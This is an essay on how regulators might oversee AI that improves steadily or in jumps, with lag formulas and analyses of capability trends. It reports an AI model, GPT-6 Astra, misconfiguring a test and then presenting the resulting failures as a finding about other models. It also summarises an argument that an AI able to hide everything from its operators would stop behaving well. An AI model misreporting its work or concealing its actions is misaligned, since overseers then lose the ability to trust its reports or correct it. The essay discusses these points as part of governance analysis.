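# Designing oversight institutions for steadily improving AI

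## Steady growth, sudden jumps and the institutions that might oversee AI

An oversight institution for artificial intelligence is a body with the power to examine AI models, set conditions on how companies build or use them, and change those conditions as the models change. Drug agencies and bank supervisors do comparable work. Overseeing AI is harder because the models keep improving. Developers release a new frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached) every few months, so a rule written for one generation mostly governs its successors.

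How hard it is to oversee improving AI depends on whether it improves steadily or in jumps. If capability grows at a roughly constant rate, a regulator can estimate what models will be able to do in two years and write rules in advance, but a sudden jump would make that estimate useless when it matters most. Much of the thinking on this question comes from a long dispute among AI researchers and forecasters about "takeoff", the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it.

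### What counts as steady

Growth is steady when capability rises by a roughly constant amount per year on a stated scale. The scale has to be stated because capability has no natural unit. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a scale from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, the field's standard tests. They gave each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and assumed that the score depends on the gap between the two, following an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The research group Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but in different units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original units, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, close to a straight line, even though the method doesn't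 use dates.

The same progress looks quite different in another unit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated success rate. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in line with their capability number, and that each whole unit of capability multiplies the horizon by e to the power 3.69. A year's gain of 0.55 units therefore multiplies it by e to the power 2.03, or about 7.6. Take a model that starts at one-hour tasks and let its successors follow the trend:

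| Years passed | Capability gained | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 hour |
| 1 | 0.55 | 7.6 hours |
| 2 | 1.10 | 58 hours |
| 3 | 1.65 | about 440 hours |

The middle and right-hand columns describe the same history. Values in the middle column rise by the same amount each year, forming a straight line, while those in the right-hand column are multiplied by the same factor each year, forming an exponential curve.

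*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that neither the ECI nor time horizon gives the true picture. The even spacing of the ECI comes from the S-curve its makers assumed, much as the spacing of IQ points comes from a statistical convention. Time horizon is no better, because if it were the right measure, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before Opus 4.5 combined. The scales are mostly useful just for ranking models. For a regulator, then, "steady" means that a trend on some scale predicts the next reading on that scale well, not that the world will change by equal amounts each year.

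### What counts as a jump

A discontinuity is an advance far above the past trend, usually measured by how many years of earlier progress it delivers at once. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a historical study by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, gives an example. A technology stands at 600 units and has been gaining two units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the invention arrived 95 years early. The researchers call anything from 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and anything above that a large one.

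*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives, and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate in one jump. The trends were chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps, so the count is closer to a ceiling than to an average. The count also depends on the curve one expects progress to follow. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ship sizes grow linearly or exponentially, but Grace notes that British warships had been growing along a steeper curve, against which the ship was only 11 or 13 years early.

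The *Great Eastern* also shows why "sudden" and "fast" need separate words. It was a sudden advance, yet shipbuilders took some forty years to exceed it on many measures. Growth can be fast without being sudden if it accelerates along a smooth curve until each month brings as much progress as a year once did, with no single model standing above the trend. Writers on takeoff long called this smooth path "slow". The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* makes the fair objection that the smooth path may well take less time, because moderately capable AI can speed up the research that leads to the next model.

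Recent AI has produced little that would count as a sudden jump under the historians' ten-year cutoff. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from June 2026, pooled about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and placed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model known for its hacking ability, around seven months ahead of trend. That is far below the cutoff, but on the general trend in the table above, the time horizon more than triples in seven months, which would matter to an agency that needs a year to write a rule.

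### Why gradual progress should help

The best-known case for expecting AI progress to be smooth comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of an extraordinarily capable AI would itself be enormously useful, so it would transform the economy before the full version arrived. From this he predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

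The standard counterexample to gradual progress is human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours but no comparable technology, which suggests that a small change in design can produce a huge change in results. Christiano answers that evolution was never selecting for technology, whereas AI companies select for usefulness at every step. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reached a similar view. It reviewed the main arguments for a jump in progress around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and found none of them convincing, but called the question open. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that even Christiano, gradualism's leading advocate, gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, which is too high a risk for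 an institution that works only under gradual progress.

If AI improves steadily, institutions can learn about the next generation of models from where the current one fails, what criminals try to do with it, and which safeguards hold. Mistakes happen while the models are still weak enough for society to absorb the damage. A regulator who finds that a test missed a hazard can fix the test before it is used on a more dangerous model. For these reasons, *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a commentary on the takeoff debate, concludes that people who expect slow takeoff should put more effort into governance and institutional capacity. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tried to state the strongest version of the safety case and reports that it was "stronger than we initially expected".

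All of this assumes that the next model will resemble the last in the ways that matter for safety, and critics dispute that assumption.

### Smooth curves, abrupt harm

In the debate transcript Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, grants that one can always find a smooth curve somewhere in the history of an invention, but argues that "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways". For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did, and it produced no useful power. In his more worrying example, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to behave well, since it would expect them to catch it, while an AI that could hide everything would not. The two might score almost the same on any capability index, but a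 regulator could learn almost nothing about the stronger one from the weaker one's good behaviour.

History offers firmer evidence that smooth inputs can yield a sudden output. Early aeroplanes gained speed and range a little at a time, but ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919. That year a plane first had the range to cross without stopping, and it made the trip at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Missiles caused a similar jump in 1957. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can only cross an ocean if it starts at several thousand knots, and the first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace adds that anyone who had plotted rocket speeds could have seen the jump coming. Such forecasts could help oversight where the threshold is known, as the width of the Atlantic was, but nobody has a comparable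 figure for how skilled a model must be to let an amateur make a dangerous pathogen.

Economic statistics give late warning too. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI can grow smoothly for years while still too small a part of the economy to show up in the statistics. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of output and triples every year while the rest of the economy stays the same size. It adds 0.2% to output in the first year and 0.6% in the second, which a statistician could easily mistake for noise. In the sixth year it adds nearly half of the original output. A legislature that waits for the effect to appear in national accounts will have perhaps two years to act.

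### What the pandemic suggests

Gradual progress gives institutions warning, but they might not use it, and COVID-19 has become the main test case. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) that most governments wasted the same advantages during the pandemic that people expect from slow takeoff. They had the experience of SARS, but its lessons did not carry over to a virus that spread from people without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's notice from China and mostly failed to stock protective equipment or build up testing. Agreement that the danger was serious came late, and many people were still calling it overblown in March 2020.

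Krakovna expected gradual change to make agreement on AI even harder, because each advance soon seems ordinary and people stop counting it as real AI. She imagined a household robot in every home: some owners would worry more about advanced AI, while others would point to their harmless robot as proof that there was nothing to fear. Wiblin discusses a real case from 2026 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* He allows that Mythos may not have been a great leap, and may only have made people notice hacking abilities that had been building for months.

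Other participants thought the analogy was weak. The virus spread everywhere within weeks of being discovered, which looks more like a sudden takeoff than a slow one. Governments did act within about two months, and that delay would be tolerable if AI gave them years. The causes of bad behaviour in AI may also stay much the same as models get stronger, so early lessons would transfer. Krakovna answered that the proper comparison is with the years of poor preparation before 2020. This seems right, because governments had plenty of time and several earlier outbreaks to learn from. But she later noted that countries generally moved faster against the Omicron variant than against the original virus. Practice on similar threats seems to help, which is a modest argument for setting up an AI regulator early and giving it small cases to decide.

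### When a constant rate is still too fast

Even an alert institution can fall behind a steady trend. Regulatory lag is the time between the evidence behind a rule and the moment an official applies the rule to a model. The lag multiplied by the growth rate gives the distance the frontier has moved in the meantime. With a two-year lag and the growth in the table, lawmakers who studied models capable of one-hour tasks would see their rule applied to models capable of 58-hour tasks.

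Competition makes oversight harder. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is between four and five months of progress at 0.55 units a year. A regulator who refuses one company's model may therefore delay the capability by only that long, unless the refusal also binds the company's rivals. So slow takeoff is not necessarily safer. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that it is more likely to end well overall, but not unambiguously safer.

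Overseeing AI involves the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, control is easy, but nobody knows which effects to control. Later the effects are clear, but firms and customers have built habits and investments around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Steady growth eases the early problem somewhat, because people can use the trend to forecast capability, though not its consequences. It doesn't ease the later problem, because every generation of models adds users who would lose by its withdrawal. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse, but some decisions in AI are irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because nobody can recall the copies.

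### Four candidate institutions

*Advanced AI governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, catalogues many proposals for dealing with this dilemma. Four of them matter most for a regulator that expects steady growth.

A review board is a standing group that examines a model, or a planned change to one, and approves it, refuses it or attaches conditions. Hospital ethics committees are the familiar precedent. A board can respond to a danger that no rule covers, but its reviews take experts' time, and experts are scarce.

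Under licensing, a company needs an authority's permission to train, use or release a model, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The law must define which models need a licence, usually by setting a threshold of size or capability. The faster the technology improves, the sooner a fixed threshold becomes outdated.

In staged deployment, a developer releases a model to progressively larger groups, with a check before each expansion. Project Glasswing is a voluntary example. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic limited Mythos to a few major technology companies. Staging produces evidence from real use while few people have access. It offers little protection if the first users can do serious damage with the model, or if thieves can copy it.

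Under standards updating, a specialist body writes test methods and safeguards and revises them on a schedule, and the law requires companies to meet the current version. The technical details can then change without a new statute. However, the people who attend the body's committee gain influence over the standards, and companies can usually afford to send more people than anyone else.

A government could combine these, for instance with a licence that requires staged release and a board that decides when each stage may begin.

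### How to judge them

The design of an oversight institution can start with lag, which determines how old the evidence behind a decision will be. An institution can shorten the lag by deciding faster or by writing rules for the models it expects, but rules written in advance are only as good as the forecast they rely on.

An authority can also err by permitting a model that causes harm or by refusing one that would have done good. Unlike the first error, the second usually has no identifiable victims and leads to no public inquiry, so officials who answer only for visible failures will tend to refuse too many models. A fair assessment therefore has to estimate the losses that nobody reports.

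The cost of a review includes the regulator's budget, the developer's paperwork and the value lost while the product waits. The cost per model matters more as releases become more frequent. A regulator could manage a review that takes six specialists three months if it had to do two a year, but not if it had to do two a month.

Oversight rules should be hard to game because developers know them and have reason to work around them. A company can train a model to do well on a published test without making it safer, or split one large upgrade into several small ones that each fall below the threshold for review.

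The last criterion is how well a design performs when growth stops being steady. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts growth in the ECI at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, so a body with a constant two-year lag went from about 16 points behind the frontier to about 30. A design that could cope only with the earlier rate would already have failed.

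## Measuring how fast capability grows and whether the rate has changed

A regulator who plans around a growth rate has to estimate it and notice if it changes. Both are harder than reading a slope off a chart, because the scale for measuring capability is itself an estimate and developers hold much of the best evidence about their newest models.

### From test scores to a slope

The S-shaped curve behind the ECI comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the standard formula for the chance p that a model passes a question:

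p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply success depends on ability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. No model needs a score on every benchmark. A 2023 model and a 2026 model may have no useful benchmark in common, but models released in between share benchmarks with both, so all of them can be placed on one scale.

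The drawback is that Epoch AI refits the index as data comes in, so any new score can change the estimates for other models, even if nobody has retested them. In November 2026 it also switched to a new statistical method. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the switch moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

Epoch AI estimates the growth rate by fitting a straight line through the scores of models that set a record on release. It fits separate lines for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and for other models. In the data of 1 September 2026, reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced them in September 2024, while the others gained 6 a year. At 14 points a year, a gain as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 takes about 17 months. Epoch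 AI's earlier estimate, 8 points a year before a certain date and 15 after it, differs partly because it split the history by date instead of by type of model.

### Testing for the 2024 break

Two lines will nearly always fit past data better than one, so the better fit is weak evidence that the rate changed. Epoch AI's April 2026 study therefore judged curves by how well they predicted data that had not been used to fit them. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning coding. The time horizons came from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models.

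The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Two others allowed a break, either between reasoning and non-reasoning models or at a point estimated from the data. The other five curved upwards to different degrees, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a finite date. For the ECI, the researchers started with models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores, then repeated the prediction after adding each new model. They ranked the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. They also dropped observations to see whether the top-ranked curve changed, and prepared the data in four ways, partly to keep a cluster of releases from looking like faster progress.

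Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across three of the four measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a slope two to three times as steep, which a smooth curve has trouble following. But on any single measure, several of the upward-bending curves predicted about as well. This matters for planning because two straight lines imply that growth has settled at a new constant rate, while an exponential implies that it will keep speeding up. The April data could show that the rate had risen, but not whether it would hold steady or keep rising.

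WeirdML V2 was the only measure for which a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. Another possibility is that the acceleration is narrow. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to grade.

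### Time horizons and the limits of the task set

Time horizons are easier to picture, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates them. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its hundred-odd software tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It runs a model six times on each task, then fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the task takes a human. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%.

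The horizon averages over quite uneven skill. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than someone who knows the code.

The growth rate depends heavily on where one starts counting. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the trend from 2019 through 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling every four months on data from 2024 and 2025, and every three months on 2025 alone. A model that starts at one-hour tasks shows how much this choice matters:

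| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 hours |
| 2024–2025 | 4 months | 8 times | 64 hours |
| 2025 only | 3 months | 16 times | 256 hours |

A longer history gives a steadier estimate but includes years that may no longer be relevant. Cotra's forecast shows the danger. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, a guess she had already raised above the long-run trend. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low.

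The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. To make such an estimate, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and Opus 4.6 was passing some of the hardest. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to eight or 20 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

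Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it. The problem remained in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these R&D-relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

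### How one test can leap while the index climbs steadily

A sudden rise on one benchmark is much weaker evidence of faster progress than it looks, and the logistic formula explains why. Take an imaginary test with a difficulty of 163 on the ECI scale and a discrimination of 1 per point. Let the best model start at 156 and gain exactly 14 points a year:

| Months passed | Index | Score on the test |
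|---|---|---|
| 0 | 156.0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 159.5 | 3% |
| 6 | 163.0 | 50% |
| 9 | 166.5 | 97% |
| 12 | 170.0 | 99.9% |

The index rises by 3.5 points every quarter. The test score barely changes in the first quarter, rises 47 percentage points in each of the next two, and is then close to its maximum. To someone tracking only the test, progress would appear to stall, surge and stall again.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out an unfamiliar environment, followed much the same path in 2026. Frontier models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. The best ECI score rose by about ten points over those months, which is faster than the trend but far less than a hundredfold change.

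Some of the leap came from how OpenAI ran the test. It used an adapter that kept the model's reasoning between steps, and the software vendor MindStudio points out that OpenAI compared the result with those of older models tested without it. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. That is still a steep climb in eight months, but a regulator who had tied a legal duty to the ARC score would have had to decide which setup counted.

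### Did growth break from its trend in November 2026?

A fair check compares a model with a line fitted before it appeared, so that the model's own score doesn't affect the line. For Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, Epoch AI's release of 1 September is suitable because its latest record is Claude Fable 5, from June. Its line for reasoning models rises by 14.2 points a year, or 1.18 a month, and reaches 167.9 when extended to 9 November. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is 6.1 points above the line, or 5.2 months ahead of it at that rate.

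| Date in 2026 | Best score so far | Trend | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| 9 June (Claude Fable 5) | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 27 August (no new record) | 162.5 | 165.0 | −2.5 | −2.2 |
| 9 November (Claude Fable 5.2) | 174 | 167.9 | +6.1 | +5.2 |

The comparison should include only new records, because the line runs through scores on the days when models set records. Whenever a few months pass without a new record, the frontier falls behind the line, as it does in the August row. An official who ran the check that month might have mistakenly announced a slowdown.

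Five months is far short of AI Impacts' ten-year cutoff for a discontinuity, but it could still mean that the slope has changed. Epoch AI publishes a range that should contain the next record nine times in ten, and on 9 November its upper edge was 173.9. Fable 5.2 scored almost exactly that, but Bogaart and colleagues rightly call the score "just one data point". Even if nothing has changed, about one record in twenty should land above the upper edge. Models have been setting seven or eight records a year, so if the forecast errors are independent, a regulator that treated every such result as a warning would have roughly a 30% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

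GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder, was also above the trend line, by three or four points, when it reached 169 in September. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied Fable 5.2. The high reading is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one company's model. On public scores alone, a change of slope looks more likely than not, but another two or three records could still bring the frontier back to the old line.

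The calculation also mixes two versions of the index, which a regulator should avoid. The trend comes from the September release, while the score of 174 comes from after the change of method. Moving that score by one point either way gives a lead of between 4.3 and 6 months. A proper check would store each complete release, recompute the old records and the new one in the same release, and then measure the gap.

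An oversight institution should fix the starting date for measuring growth in advance. Growth up to Fable 5.2 averages 19 points a year if measured from GPT-5, but 27 if measured from Fable 5. Without a fixed date, either side in a dispute about regulation could pick the start that suits it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public scores leave out models that a company uses but has not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside look so far at what those models add. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use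 its models for free. The evaluators worked from records and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR found that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of technical notes, describes the AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, with too few links to the public index to compare scores directly.

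That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models belong in the fit. Different assumptions about the spread of task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic had also made fairly slow progress before late 2025, so its later rate may look faster by comparison. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

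Every record between November 2025 and June 2026 fell within two points of Epoch AI's trend line, so an outsider had little reason to suspect a break. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could have seen a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth at the old rate. He argues that this account no longer fits once the unreleased models are included.

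METR also tried to separate AI's contribution from other causes, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders have little means of checking this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted material, but not what the material was. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

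The episode also shows that a company's defensible public statement can give the wrong impression to a regulator who has nothing else to go on. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that the private version of the report put the central estimate just under two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

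### Google DeepMind's different account

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the company's trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Argon 166 on the public ECI, close to the industry-wide trend that month.

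A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's senior leaders, sounded less cautious. In an interview that The News International covered in November 2026, he said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

The two companies may really differ. Anthropic may use AI more intensively in its research, or may have been catching up after a slow period. But each company measured itself on its own private index, and only Anthropic let an outside evaluator examine the data. Until one body applies the same method to both, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement reflects a real difference between the companies.

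### Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, defines acceleration by two conditions, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, overall capability must be advancing, or Anthropic must expect it to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of research, not extra compute or some other input. In a filing for its share offering in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

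METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, goes further and argues that Anthropic has already crossed it.

The condition about AI's role is easy to satisfy, since it requires only plausibility and METR's guess was 80%. The dispute is about the factor of two. A ratio of 1.9 is just below two and its interval extends well above it, while the all-developer figure of 1.4 is further below. The baseline matters as much as the current rate. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate before AI's help became important. If an earlier sustained rate was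 faster than METR's baseline, the ratio under the policy is lower. A law that copied the threshold would need to specify the baseline dates, the index and who makes the judgement.

An oversight institution should not accept activity inside a company as a substitute for measuring capability growth. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) notes that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job, but he infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

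Staff opinion is even weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra shows that this could be consistent with only a doubling of overall progress. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside training compute, so they would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, research speed grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to rise four to nine times. Diminishing returns raise that figure to perhaps ten. This is close to the poll result, but the agreement depends on a very simple model and a loose survey. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's sample size and framing.

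### What real work adds to an index

A capability index is also a poor guide to whether a model can do a job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes giving models tasks that Epoch AI's employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grading the results by the standards applied to staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. The researchers still consider this a failure, because a manager would have sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small an output budget, so 22% of runs returned no answer, and it then reported these failures as a finding about the models.

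None of the six models in the November round, which included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard on any task. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on the ECI. A regulator who assumed that equal ECI scores meant equal ability would have badly misjudged one of them.

This test covers only one small research organisation, and people grade it by hand, which makes it slow to repeat. It can also understate progress, since Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. For oversight, the test is useful for checking how far benchmark gains carry over to open-ended work, where the evidence for acceleration is weakest.

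### What to measure, how often, and who should hold the data

A regulator should follow the overall trend with one general index and keep a small set of separate tests, some for specific dangers, such as hacking, and some for open-ended work that no computer can grade. If scores on the index start rising faster but scores on the open-ended tests do not, the likely cause is better training on problems a computer can check. If both start rising faster, the case for a real change in the rate of progress is much stronger. The regulator should also collect figures on each company's training compute and an account of how its researchers use AI. This information helps explain a change in the trend, but it can't establish that one has happened.

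Unreleased models should be included in the series from the day most of a company's staff can use them. METR used that date to place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones. This change would probably give overseers more time than any other available improvement.

Quarterly readings, plus one whenever a model sets a record, seem about right. If growth doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, new models would rise above the old trend line by about 1.2 points a month. The upper edge of Epoch AI's range is five to six points above that line, so record-setting models would typically cross it after about five months. Monthly readings would hardly help, because models set records only every six or seven weeks. After a single crossing, the regulator should look more closely. It should wait for a second record or an independent measure to confirm the crossing before it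 declares that the rate has changed and acts on its plan for faster growth.

METR also needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it had published no time horizon for several important models when it last updated its list. A public body that depends on these numbers would have to pay for enough testers to cover every frontier release.

No developer should be the sole keeper of the evidence. At Anthropic, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but the company decided what METR could see and what the public could read. A regulator needs a legal right to the complete record, including scores for unreleased models, and an independent evaluator to run the calculations. The evaluator should keep some test questions secret so that companies cannot train on them. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a reasonable ground for withholding details from the public, but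 not from a regulator bound to secrecy. The regulator could publish the index, the method and its conclusion, along with a list of the findings that rest on confidential data.

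## How often to revise the rules and keep thresholds current

Regulatory lag consists of the time officials take to write a rule and the time they then leave it in force. One formula covers both, and it gives a quick test of whether a timetable can work.

### The lag formula

Suppose capability grows by g points a year and officials need L years to turn evidence into a working rule. When the rule takes effect, the frontier is already gL points beyond the models they studied. If they replace the rule every T years, this gap widens to g(L + T) before each replacement. It then drops back to gL, because the new rule is also based on evidence that is L years old.

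Epoch AI estimated in September that AI was improving by 14 ECI points a year. At that rate, a rule that took 18 months to make would be 21 points behind when it took effect, slightly more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If rules were replaced every two years, the gap would grow to 49 points before the next one took effect.

For a quantity that doubles every d months, the gap is a ratio that starts at 2^(12L/d) and grows to 2^(12(L+T)/d). The last two columns use doubling times that researchers have estimated for time horizons:

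| Timetable | 14 points a year | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-month process, new rule every 2 years | 21 to 49 points | 6 to 64 times | 23 to 1,450 times |
| 18-month process, new rule every year | 21 to 35 points | 6 to 20 times | 23 to 181 times |
| 3-month process, new rule every 2 years | 3.5 to 31.5 points | 1.3 to 14 times | 1.7 to 108 times |
| 3-month process, new rule every year | 3.5 to 17.5 points | 1.3 to 4.4 times | 1.7 to 13 times |

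If the rules were revised on the slowest timetable and task length doubled at the faster rate, a rule written for models that can do one-hour tasks would end up governing models that can do tasks that take a person more than eight months of full-time work.

Annual revision alone doesn't narrow the gap between the rules and current AI on the day a revision takes effect, whereas a faster drafting process narrows it throughout the cycle. The average gap is g(L + T/2), where g is the rate of AI progress, L is the drafting time and T is the interval between revisions. Cutting one month from the drafting time therefore reduces the average gap as much as cutting two months from the interval. If each review takes 18 months, yearly reviews help less than they seem to, and the agency would have to run two at once for half of every year.

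The formula can also show how often rules must be revised to keep the gap within a chosen limit. To keep it to 20 points, a regulator must hold L + T to at most 20/14 years, or about 17 months. With a three-month process, that means a new rule at least every 14 months. With an 18-month process, no schedule is fast enough, because the gap is already 21 points on a rule's first day. If growth doubled to 28 points a year, even a regulator with a three-month process would need a new rule every five or six months.

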